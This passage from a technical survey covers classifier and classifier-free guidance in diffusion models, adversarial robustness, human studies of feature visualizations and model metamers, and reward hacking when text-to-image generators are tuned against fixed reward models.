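|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | No guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | No guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

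For the conditional model, a larger guidance scale steadily improves precision and the Inception Score but halves recall. FID depends on both quality and variety, and is best at a scale of 1. With guidance, the diffusion model beat BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN at the time, which had an FID of 6.95 at this resolution.

With an unconditional model and a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 percent for the intended class, yet Dhariwal and Nichol found that the images did not look like that class. Increasing the scale to 10 raised the probability to nearly 100 percent, and images for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis. In searches without a prior, by contrast, higher confidence has often gone with less recognizable images.

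By Bayes' rule, guiding the unconditional model with an accurate classifier at a scale of 1 should make it equivalent to a conditional model. Its FID should then be close to the conditional model's 10.94, but it was 33.03, worse than with no guidance. Ho and Salimans also point out that guiding an unconditional model at a scale of $w+1$ should give the same results as guiding a conditional model at $w$. But at a scale of 10, the conditional model's Inception Score is about three times the unconditional model's, and a difference of 1 in scale seems unlikely to explain this. The step-by-step approximation may account for some of the gap. The rest suggests that the classifier's gradient is a poor substitute for what the conditional model learns about each class, even though the classifier was trained on noisy images.

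Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Their random samples support this to some extent. Some even avoid the kind of fault seen in DeepDream, which produced dumbbells with arms attached. For example, the guided model produced a tench (a fish) with no person holding it, and the GAN samples shown beside it included no such image. But the numerical evidence comes from FID and similar measures, which also depend on a trained network.

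### Guidance as an attack on the quality measures

The Inception Score and FID both use Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Ho and Salimans objected that each guidance step follows a classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does, so guidance might improve these measures partly by fooling Inception-v3. The same doubt had already arisen about the high Inception Score of images that Santurkar and colleagues generated with a robust classifier.

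To find out whether the improvement requires a classifier's gradient, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion network to work both with and without class labels by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples, usually 10 or 20 percent. At each sampling step, the network makes two predictions of the noise, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

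The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions replaces a classifier's gradient. By Bayes' rule, $p(y|x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t|y)/p(x_t)$, so if both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an exact classifier's log-probability. For real networks, the combined prediction is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

This method, classifier-free guidance, produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety. The table gives results for ImageNet at 128×128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

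| $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The best FID, 2.43, beats the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol obtained with a classifier at the same resolution. These results show that large gains on the two measures don't require attacking a classifier, but they don't show how much of the gain from classifier guidance came from such an attack.

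They also make a high score a less reliable sign of trouble. An Inception Score of 421, reached without a classifier gradient, is well above the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for ImageNet's training photographs. Strongly guided samples have saturated colours and little variety, but each tends to be a clear example of its class, which raises the Inception Score. Only the second condition of a failed search, that people don't see the named thing in the image, can distinguish these samples from fooling images.

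### A CLIP model that can read noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol suggested using a version of CLIP trained on noisy images, so that a caption could guide the sampling. GLIDE, a later text-to-image diffusion model from OpenAI, took this approach. The sampling procedure stays the same, except that the gradient of the CLIP score replaces the classifier's gradient.

The substitution makes sense because of how CLIP learns. If its training worked perfectly, the scaled CLIP score for an image $x$ and a caption $c$ would equal

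$$\log \frac{p(x, c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} = \log p(c|x) - \log p(c)$$

plus a constant. The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient is that of $\log p(c|x)$, as guidance requires. A real CLIP model only approximates this on captioned images, and the high scores that CLIP gives to noise show how wrong it can be elsewhere.

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues) cites GLIDE as an example of guidance with a noise-aware model. The paper describes training noise-aware models as effective but often infeasible, because it takes a lot of computation and sometimes requires data that can't be shared, such as medical images. As a result, few of these models are publicly available.

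### An adversarially trained guide

Training on noisy images already makes a classifier's gradients somewhat easier for people to interpret, as randomized smoothing does. Kawar and colleagues added adversarial training to see if it would help further. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture and trained it from scratch on ImageNet images 128 pixels wide. At each training step, they mixed a photograph with a random amount of noise, then altered the result with up to seven gradient steps to fool the classifier, staying within an L2 distance of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

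Without a diffusion model, the two classifiers behaved differently. When Kawar and colleagues changed photographs to raise the probability of another class, the ordinary classifier's gradient added more adversarial noise and the robust classifier's led to images closer to the new class. Guidance of Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional diffusion model gave a much smaller difference:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
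|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with an ordinary classifier lowered FID by about 2.9, and making the classifier robust lowered it by a further 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the best FID was 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the robust one, compared with 7.67 without guidance. Kawar and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these figures vary by chance.

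Their survey found a clearer difference. For each of 200 randomly chosen classes, they made one image with each classifier, using the same random seed. Raters saw the class name and chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the description, or said the two were the same. Raters favoured the robust classifier's image in 40.4 percent of 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4 percent. Among raters who chose a side, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5 percent of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5 percent.

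The robust classifier used a scale of 1 and the ordinary one a scale of 0.5, because those scales gave each its best FID. Part of the preference could therefore come from stronger guidance, which makes images clearer examples of their class but less varied. But with both at a scale of 1, the robust classifier still had slightly better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). Kawar and colleagues note that the best scale of 1 agrees with theory, since other scales don't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution. This agreement means little for a conditional diffusion model, which already aims at $p(x|y)$ and in theory needs no guidance.

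The small effect suggests that the classifier's robustness matters much less when the prior is strong. However, the comparison considerably favored the ordinary classifier, which had been trained on noisy images and guided a diffusion model already conditioned on the class. The robust classifier had also been trained against weaker attacks than Santurkar and colleagues' classifier, which was trained with an L2 limit of 3. The gap might be larger with a classifier that had never been trained on noise and a diffusion model that depended on it for the class.

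Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) describe an alternative to adversarial training in *DiffAug*. They add noise to each training photograph, remove it with a single step of a diffusion model, and train the classifier on the imperfect result. They report that adapting this idea to guidance classifiers improves the classifiers' gradients and the generated images.

### Judges trained only on clean images

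Most available classifiers, including the public CLIP models, were trained only on clean images, so without adjustment they fail early in sampling, when images are noisiest. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify celebrity photographs by sex, then tested it on noisy versions. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the diffusion model's noising steps.

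A common solution, which EnergyDPS also uses, is to estimate the finished image at each step and give the estimate to the classifier. Rearranging the formula for the noisy mixture gives

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The program then back-propagates the classifier's log-probability through the classifier and the diffusion model. This works with any differentiable scoring function and needs no training, so researchers call it training-free guidance.

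The estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, so it may not look like a plausible image itself. If the noisy image could become a corgi facing left or a corgi facing right, the average is a blurred dog with two heads. A classifier might give each finished corgi a probability of 0.9 but the blur only 0.1. Correct guidance would average the probabilities for the finished images, which gives 0.9, but training-free guidance uses the probability for the blur, 0.1. Wallace and colleagues show a similar mismatch for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", where the one-step estimate at high noise looks unlike the finished picture.

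Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, found cases that nearly meet the definition of a failed search. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model toward "indigo bird" with a ResNet-50 trained on clean images, and tracked the classifier's error at each step. The error could fall low even when the guidance failed to produce the bird. They attribute these failures to adversarial gradients.

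They also ran 1,000 gradient steps from random backgrounds without a diffusion model, targeting the classes "cock" and "goldfinch". The ordinary ResNet-50 produced unrecognizable images. A noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the birds, and averaging the ResNet-50's gradient over ten augmentations brought out some of the birds' colour and shape. Training on noise therefore improves the classifier itself as well as making it usable during sampling.

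### The limits of a smoothness proof

Shen and colleagues offer a proof that training-free guidance is more exposed to adversarial gradients. Suppose that the judge's error on an image is never more than $C$. If one averages the error over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the result cannot change faster than

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of L2 distance. A classifier trained on noisy images behaves roughly like this average, so small changes to the image should have a limited effect. An ordinary classifier comes with no such limit.

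The limit is loose for images. With $C = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, it allows the error to change by about 8 per unit of distance. A barely visible perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 would then be allowed to change the error by 24, which is more than its whole range. The limit grows to about 800 per unit at $\sigma = 0.01$, near the end of sampling, when the image acquires its fine detail. Ordinary classifiers have no such guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that a particular one is more sensitive, or that its guided images are worse. The experiments with cocks and goldfinches are better evidence on that point.

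Other random changes also smooth the error, so Shen and colleagues shift, resize, recolour or partly blank out the estimated image and average the gradients. They also adjust the size of each guidance step to the size of the gradient. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward text prompts, and measured the results with the larger ViT-L/14 to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. Because it also changes the step size, the score doesn't show how much the random changes contributed. Two of the earlier methods occasionally drew badly shaped objects, which Shen and colleagues think adversarial gradients may explain. They acknowledge that such gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

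### Gradients that cancel out

Guidance from an ordinary classifier can also fail without exploiting the score. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) built a simple dataset of four kinds of sports ball on white backgrounds and used it to compare an ordinary classifier with a noise-trained one. The ordinary classifier was 99.2 percent accurate on clean images but only 26.65 percent accurate on noisy ones, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. During sampling, its gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles to one another, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are.

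Steps like these produce little net movement. Four hundred steps of length 1 in the same direction end 400 units from the starting point, but 400 steps at right angles to one another end only 20 units away. The researchers therefore tried the one-step estimate, which gives the classifier a cleaner image, and the Adam optimizer, which averages the gradient over recent steps. The table shows FID and the share of finished images that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class.

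| Adjustment | Noise-trained: target class | Noise-trained: FID | Ordinary: target class | Ordinary: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| One-step estimate | 81.3% | 38.1 | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Adam | 92.2% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Both | 78.1% | 34.5 | 85.9% | 24.3 |

Without adjustments, guidance by the ordinary classifier did not raise that classifier's own score above chance. The optimization itself failed, unlike with a fooling image, which gets a high score without depicting the class. Averaging alone didn't help, because random directions remain uninformative when averaged. Both adjustments together worked about as well as the noise-trained classifier, though each figure comes from only 64 images, so small differences mean little.

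In 2025, Vaeth and colleagues replaced Adam with a simple moving average, in which each new gradient counts for 1 percent and the previous average for 99 percent. They tested it on larger samples with a class-specific FID, which compares generated images with training photographs of the target class only. On small celebrity photographs, the ordinary classifier with the one-step estimate and this average reached an FID of 13.9, better than the unmodified noise-trained classifier at any scale they tried. With three kinds of sports ball, guidance toward baseballs lowered this FID from 155.2 to 18.5 and raised the share of images that the classifier labelled as baseballs from 29.6 to 91.1 percent.

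The class-specific FID is the stronger evidence because it is computed with a network that was not used for guidance. Patterns that only fooled the guiding classifier would be unlikely to make the images so much more similar to real baseballs.

### Searching for a better starting noise

Much like DiG-IN, Wallace and colleagues' method, DOODL, adjusts Stable Diffusion's starting noise to raise the judge's score for the finished image, so it doesn't need the one-step estimate. Ordinary back-propagation through all 50 sampling steps would take close to a terabyte of memory, so DOODL uses a reversible version of the sampling process, which can recompute earlier steps as needed instead of storing them.

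Each round averages the guiding model's error over 16 crops of the image, limits the size of the gradient and rescales the starting noise to its original length. The rescaling matters because random noise with this many values nearly always has about the same length, and the diffusion model was trained only on such noise. A typical run takes 10 to 50 rounds of about 45 seconds each, while one-step guidance produces an entire image in 33 seconds.

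Wallace and colleagues argue that changing the starting noise tends to change what the picture shows, as changing a GAN's latent code does. They report that DOODL beat one-step guidance in automatic measures and human ratings. Unlike one-step guidance, DOODL could also use a bird-species classifier to draw birds that Stable Diffusion could not draw from their names. The guiding models in these tests were trained only on clean images, so the improvement came from a better search. But DOODL also uses crops, a form of augmentation, so the complete sampling process may not explain all of the improvement.

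### Plausible pictures that mislead the judge

When images are optimized with a diffusion model, the classifier's errors tend to appear in plausible pictures. Vaeth and colleagues may have found an example when they used their moving average to guide a diffusion model of larger celebrity photographs toward female faces. The classifier labeled more than 99 percent of the results female. But when the unguided model would have produced a man, guidance changed the face only slightly, toward features the classifier treats as female. The class-specific FID improved by 7.5 points, so the changes were at least partly real. Nobody outside the team judged how many of the altered faces looked female.

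*NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model toward images that a classifier will mislabel. It generated 50 images at each of four guidance strengths to test the effect on ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer. Stronger guidance fooled the classifiers more often. A diffusion model can therefore produce images that mislead a classifier, and a classifier's gradient can guide it to them.

It is unclear how often ordinary guidance produces an adversarial image by accident. Dhariwal and Nichol compared images with their intended classes by eye, and the raters in Kawar and colleagues' survey knew the class before they chose. Neither test measured how many guided images a person would name correctly without the label.

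## What people see in the optimized images

Several teams have shown optimized images to people who had no part in making them. The experiments tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour, whether people can tell what the images show, and whether image changes found using a network alter what people report seeing.

### Predicting a unit's response

If a feature visualization shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs activate that unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1. The other activated it very little. They also saw nine reference images with very high activations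 for that channel and nine with very low ones. These reference images were either photographs or visualizations made with the 2017 Fourier method.

Ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with the visualizations and 92 percent with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72 versus 91 percent, and people familiar with neural networks did no better than others. Channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some reassurance about the pictures selected for earlier papers. However, that comparison had only ten participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

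Photographs have an advantage in this task because the participant must also judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that visualizations are meant to explain how a network handles natural images. But *Feature Visualization* had claimed, more specifically, that optimization separates what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by covering part of a photograph.

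Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants chose the copy with the higher activation. If a unit responds to a dog's eyes and not to the rest of its face, a good visualization should help people see that covering the eyes lowers the activation more. A separate group of 50 online participants saw each type of reference image.

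| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Visualizations | 82% | 67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Visualizations thus helped people no more than photographs did, on a task that should have favoured visualizations. Someone who sees no reference images can still be right 63 percent of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

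Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped more than visualizations for every network on which the researchers compared the two. Visualizations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those of an ordinary one, but still much less than photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers also replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of activations. Participants' accuracy with visualizations then fell almost to chance.

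These experiments measured how well the visualizations helped people predict a unit's responses, not how recognizable the images were. A participant could see a clear feather in a visualization and still predict the unit's responses poorly. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations and photographs activate a network's earlier layers differently, which may be why.

### Recognizing metamers

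Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people what optimized images show. Their images were metamers, a term from the study of perception for stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response. To make one, they chose a photograph $x_0$ and a stage $k$ of a frozen network, started from white noise, and changed the noise until its activations $f_k$ matched those of the photograph:

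$$\min_x \; \frac{\lVert f_k(x) - f_k(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert f_k(x_0) \rVert}$$

Maximizing a score often pushes a unit far beyond its normal range, and those extreme activations could explain why the resulting images are unreadable. Matching avoids this problem, because a metamer has nearly the same activations as a real photograph at the chosen stage and every later one. If people still cannot recognize the metamer, the network must be insensitive to differences that matter to them.

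Between 20 and 23 people took part in each visual experiment. They saw an image followed by a mask of noise, then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. Metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks looked much like the original photographs. People recognized metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages, although the networks still classified these metamers correctly. The pattern was the same for networks trained on much larger datasets or without labels. In a parallel experiment with speech-recognition networks, late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

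Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognizable in all five robust networks in the main comparison. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues also added an image prior, a penalty on total variation, when they made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet. This helped too, but less than adversarial training, and the metamers remained far less recognizable than photographs. Late-stage metamers from the robust networks were not fully recognizable either.

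More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, neither adversarially trained, resisted attacks about equally well, yet people recognized the metamers of one much more often. Something about adversarial training helps, but a network's accuracy under attack does not reliably predict how recognizable its optimized images will be.

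Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. Average recognition by these networks closely tracked recognition by people, so much of what makes a metamer unrecognizable is specific to the network that produced it. This supports the common practice of checking optimized images with other networks, provided there are many of them. A single second network is less reliable, since many of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images also fooled a second network. The correlation includes metamers from early stages, which nearly everyone recognizes, and from late stages, which hardly anyone recognizes, so it may not help much in judging a single ambiguous image.

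The researchers always looked at sample images before running an experiment. They could see the largest effects but found it hard to predict the results with certainty. Informal inspection is therefore probably enough to show that unconstrained ascent on an ordinary network produces something like noise, but it is much weaker evidence that one constrained method gives clearer images than another.

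### Changing what people report

Changing an image along perceptually aligned gradients should change what people see in it, not only how a second network classifies it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories.

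The images were photographs altered by gradient steps on a frozen ResNet-50, either an ordinary one or one adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 1, 3 or 10. Some changes were meant to move the network's answer away from the correct category, and others to move it toward a chosen one. The largest change in the main comparison had an L2 norm of 30, which, if spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels out of 256. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognize a photograph after random changes of up to 30.

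Changes found with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With changes found using the robust network trained at a limit of 3, people no longer named the original animal in about 90 percent of reports. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not make people choose it more often, so the effect depended on the direction of change that the robust network supplied.

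This experiment is the clearest human evidence that people can become more likely to see a class in an image as a robust classifier's score for that class rises. It also affects what counts as an adversarial example. If most people, like the classifier, label an altered photograph of a frog "dog", the original label is no longer a fair standard. The changes in this experiment were up to ten times as large as those used in the network's training.

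People agreed only partly with the robust network. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, and about 40 percent of people's answers missed the intended animal. Gaziv and colleagues did not vary the architecture, and they did not search for images on which the robust network and people disagree.

### Robust classifiers that disagree

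Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran such a search in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using controversial stimuli, which are images optimized so that two models confidently give different answers. At least one model must be wrong, and people's answers indicate which.

The four judges were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L, all trained on ImageNet photographs with worst-case changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For each image, the researchers assigned class $A$ to one judge, $f_\theta$, and class $B$ to another, $f_\phi$, and minimized

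$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

This quantity approaches zero only if both judges are almost certain of their different classes. The search did not adjust pixels. It adjusted 130 numbers that went into BigGAN, of which 128 set the generator's noise and two set the mixture of classes $A$ and $B$ that it should draw. It did not use gradients either:

1. Draw 22 candidate sets of numbers from a normal distribution.
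2. Generate an image from each and record both judges' probabilities.
3. Move and reshape the distribution toward the candidates that did best.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, then generate the final image from the centre of the distribution.

With eight classes, including a lion, a golden retriever, a race car and a container ship, there were 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of judges. The researchers ran at least eight searches for every combination of assignment and judge pair, using six pairs of judges, and kept the three images from each combination on which the judges disagreed most, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty participants recruited through Prolific each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two target classes, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

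| Classifier | Agreement with people on images made to target it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

These four figures must average 50 percent. The two judges always give opposite answers and the participant must choose one, so every answer agrees with exactly one judge. Even two judges that matched people on nearly all ordinary photographs would average 50 percent on images selected because the judges disagree.

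But the individual figures could have differed. When one classifier's predictions determined people's preferences in a simulation, that classifier reached 85 to 88 percent, and the other three would have averaged about 38 percent. The even split shows that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Ambiguous images cannot explain the even split, because the majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers matched their answers only 45 to 55 percent of the time.

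The better test used 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers that had no part in making or selecting the images, so the design did not fix their average agreement with participants. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the classifiers came a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement between people. Individual classifiers ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent. Their agreement with participants had no significant relation to their accuracy under attack, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

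Some of the 14-point gap probably comes from how the images were selected. Each image misled at least one robust classifier, and similar classifiers are likely to share some of its errors. No one searched for images that divide people, which would require access to an individual observer's visual system. The gap shows that the errors extend beyond the classifiers the search attacked, but because of this selection it can't be used to estimate how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary pictures.

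### How the prior changed the failure

In an earlier experiment with controversial stimuli, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used gradient steps on pixels, with models trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust model when it was paired with an ordinary one. When both models were robust, people often could not recognize the images at all.

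BigGAN removed most of that problem. All its images contained forms that looked like objects, although Reznik and colleagues found some hard to describe, and people mostly agreed on what the images showed. The classifiers still gave wrong labels with high confidence. As with diffusion guidance, a strong prior seems to replace unreadable patterns with pictures of the wrong thing. The two experiments also differ in models, datasets and search methods, so the prior may not be the only reason for the change.

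Combining a robust classifier with a learned prior therefore does not guarantee that people will agree with the classifier. But this search deliberately looked for disagreement. An ordinary search only tries to raise one classifier's score, and people might label the highest-scoring images the same way the classifier does. The experiment shows that a generator can produce images that a classifier confidently mislabels, but it does not measure how often a search for a single class would end in such an image.

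### When people must pick from a list

All the visual experiments gave participants a list of answers. If people recognize a share $r$ of the images and guess blindly among $k$ options on the rest, their score will be

$$r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

A score of 60 percent then means that people recognized 55 percent of the images if they had nine options, but only 20 percent if they had two.

This correction is too generous because people seldom guess at random. Someone who sees a green, bumpy patch can choose "frog" over "bird" without seeing a frog. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people chose the target animal 70 percent of the time when the search started from random noise, more often than when it started from photographs. Yet the researchers report that the noise-based images were often unconvincing for some of the animals. Feather and colleagues likewise warn that people can score above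 chance with severely distorted images when they choose from 16 categories. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, people could not answer "neither" or "both", although the generator had drawn each image from a mixture of the two classes.

In forced-choice tests, negative results are more convincing than positive ones. If people perform at chance with 16 options, as they did with late-stage metamers from ordinary networks, they are unlikely to do better without a list. But they could score well on images that few of them would name correctly without one.

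Recruiting participants online matters less for the main findings. Using Mechanical Turk, the 2021 team replicated the central result of Borowski and colleagues' laboratory study, finding the same advantage for photographs. Online data need heavy screening, and in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues rejected about 57,000 of their more than 130,000 responses, some of them only because a worker had taken part before. Differences in screens and viewing distance matter more when an effect depends on fine texture, which can be hard to see in a small or distant image.

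The short lists of categories limit the conclusions more. The recognition experiments used 8, 9 or 16 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 and CLIP accepts any text. All nine categories in Gaziv and colleagues' main experiment were animals, and success was lower on average when they switched to a new set of nine. None of these studies tested images optimized to raise a CLIP score. The human evidence on those images is mainly ratings like those Crowson and colleagues collected from people who already knew the prompt.

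## Image generators tuned against fixed reward models

Developers now use the same kind of search to improve text-to-image generators, usually scoring the images with a frozen reward model. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but people would judge the images to be worse. This is a milder fault than a failed search, because people may still recognize what a hacked image shows.

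Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe several kinds of reward model. Aesthetic scores come from a small network that uses CLIP's image features but not the prompt. HPS and PickScore are CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, a similar model. Developers also use object detectors to check for the things a prompt names and text-recognition programs to check for requested words.

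Preference models typically learn from pairs of images made for the same prompt $c$. If people preferred $x^+$ to $x^-$, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability. Most of these pairs come from ordinary use of image generators, so the judge has little experience with images that a search has optimized against it.

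### Changing the noise or changing the weights

Some methods, such as DOODL, raise the reward by adjusting a single image's starting noise while the generator stays fixed. Others fine-tune the generator's weights. Optimizing the noise needs no retraining, but the search must be repeated for every image. Any exploit it finds affects only that image, whereas an exploit learned through fine-tuning can appear in every image the generator produces afterwards.

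*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual objective for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\, x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the tuned generator $p_\theta$ has moved from the original, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The exact solution is $p(x|c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$, which has the same form as classifier guidance with a large scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward makes an image about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. As with guidance, this factor is far too small to make noise-like images likely, but large enough to favour plausible images that the reward model scores too highly.

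A common algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the images with above-average rewards more likely. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes an earlier finding that this division can encourage reward hacking. Two images with rewards of 0.280 and 0.281 get normalized values of −1 and 1, the same as two images with rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, so the generator learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one.

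### An aesthetic score that rose alone

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, optimized the starting noise of FLUX, a generator that can produce an image in one step, to raise the aesthetic score of its images. They ran the optimization for 500 steps on prompts naming animals and checked the images with two reward models they had not optimized against.

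| Search | Steps | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.296 |
| No regularizer | 100 | 6.39 | 0.399 | 0.273 |
| No regularizer | 500 | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.264 |
| Penalty on the noise's length | 500 | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.288 |
| Full regularizer | 500 | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.293 |

Without a regularizer, the aesthetic score rose by about two points while both held-out scores fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts. Almost 90 percent of the drop in ImageReward came in the first 100 steps, by which point the aesthetic score had made less than a fifth of its eventual gain, so stopping early would have prevented little of the damage. Some of the drop may reflect pictures that no longer matched their prompts, a mismatch the aesthetic score does not measure.

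The regularizer keeps the noise typical. FLUX was trained to turn 65,536 independent Gaussian values into a picture, and a search can push those values into combinations that would almost never occur by chance. Checking only the length of the noise vector misses many of these combinations. For example, a checkerboard of 1s and −1s has about the same length as ordinary noise. The full regularizer penalizes an unusual mean, variance or frequency spectrum. When Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard, the pattern was still visible after 10,000 steps with penalties on length and similar statistics, but the full regularizer removed it.

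The regularized search also reached the highest aesthetic score, whereas constraints in feature visualization lowered the network's activation. Hwang and colleagues attribute the higher score to more stable gradients near typical noise. The unregularized search could in principle reach all the same images, so its lower score after 500 steps must reflect slower progress.

The choice of reward model also mattered. With PickScore as the target, both held-out scores rose even without a regularizer, ImageReward from 0.483 to 0.520 and HPSv2 from 0.275 to 0.288. PickScore takes the prompt into account and was trained on the same kind of human choices as the held-out models, so its scores should agree with theirs more often. The two experiments also used different prompts and step sizes.

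### Artifacts common to several rewards

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images. The rewards they tested were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judges whether an image fits its prompt (ORM), and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

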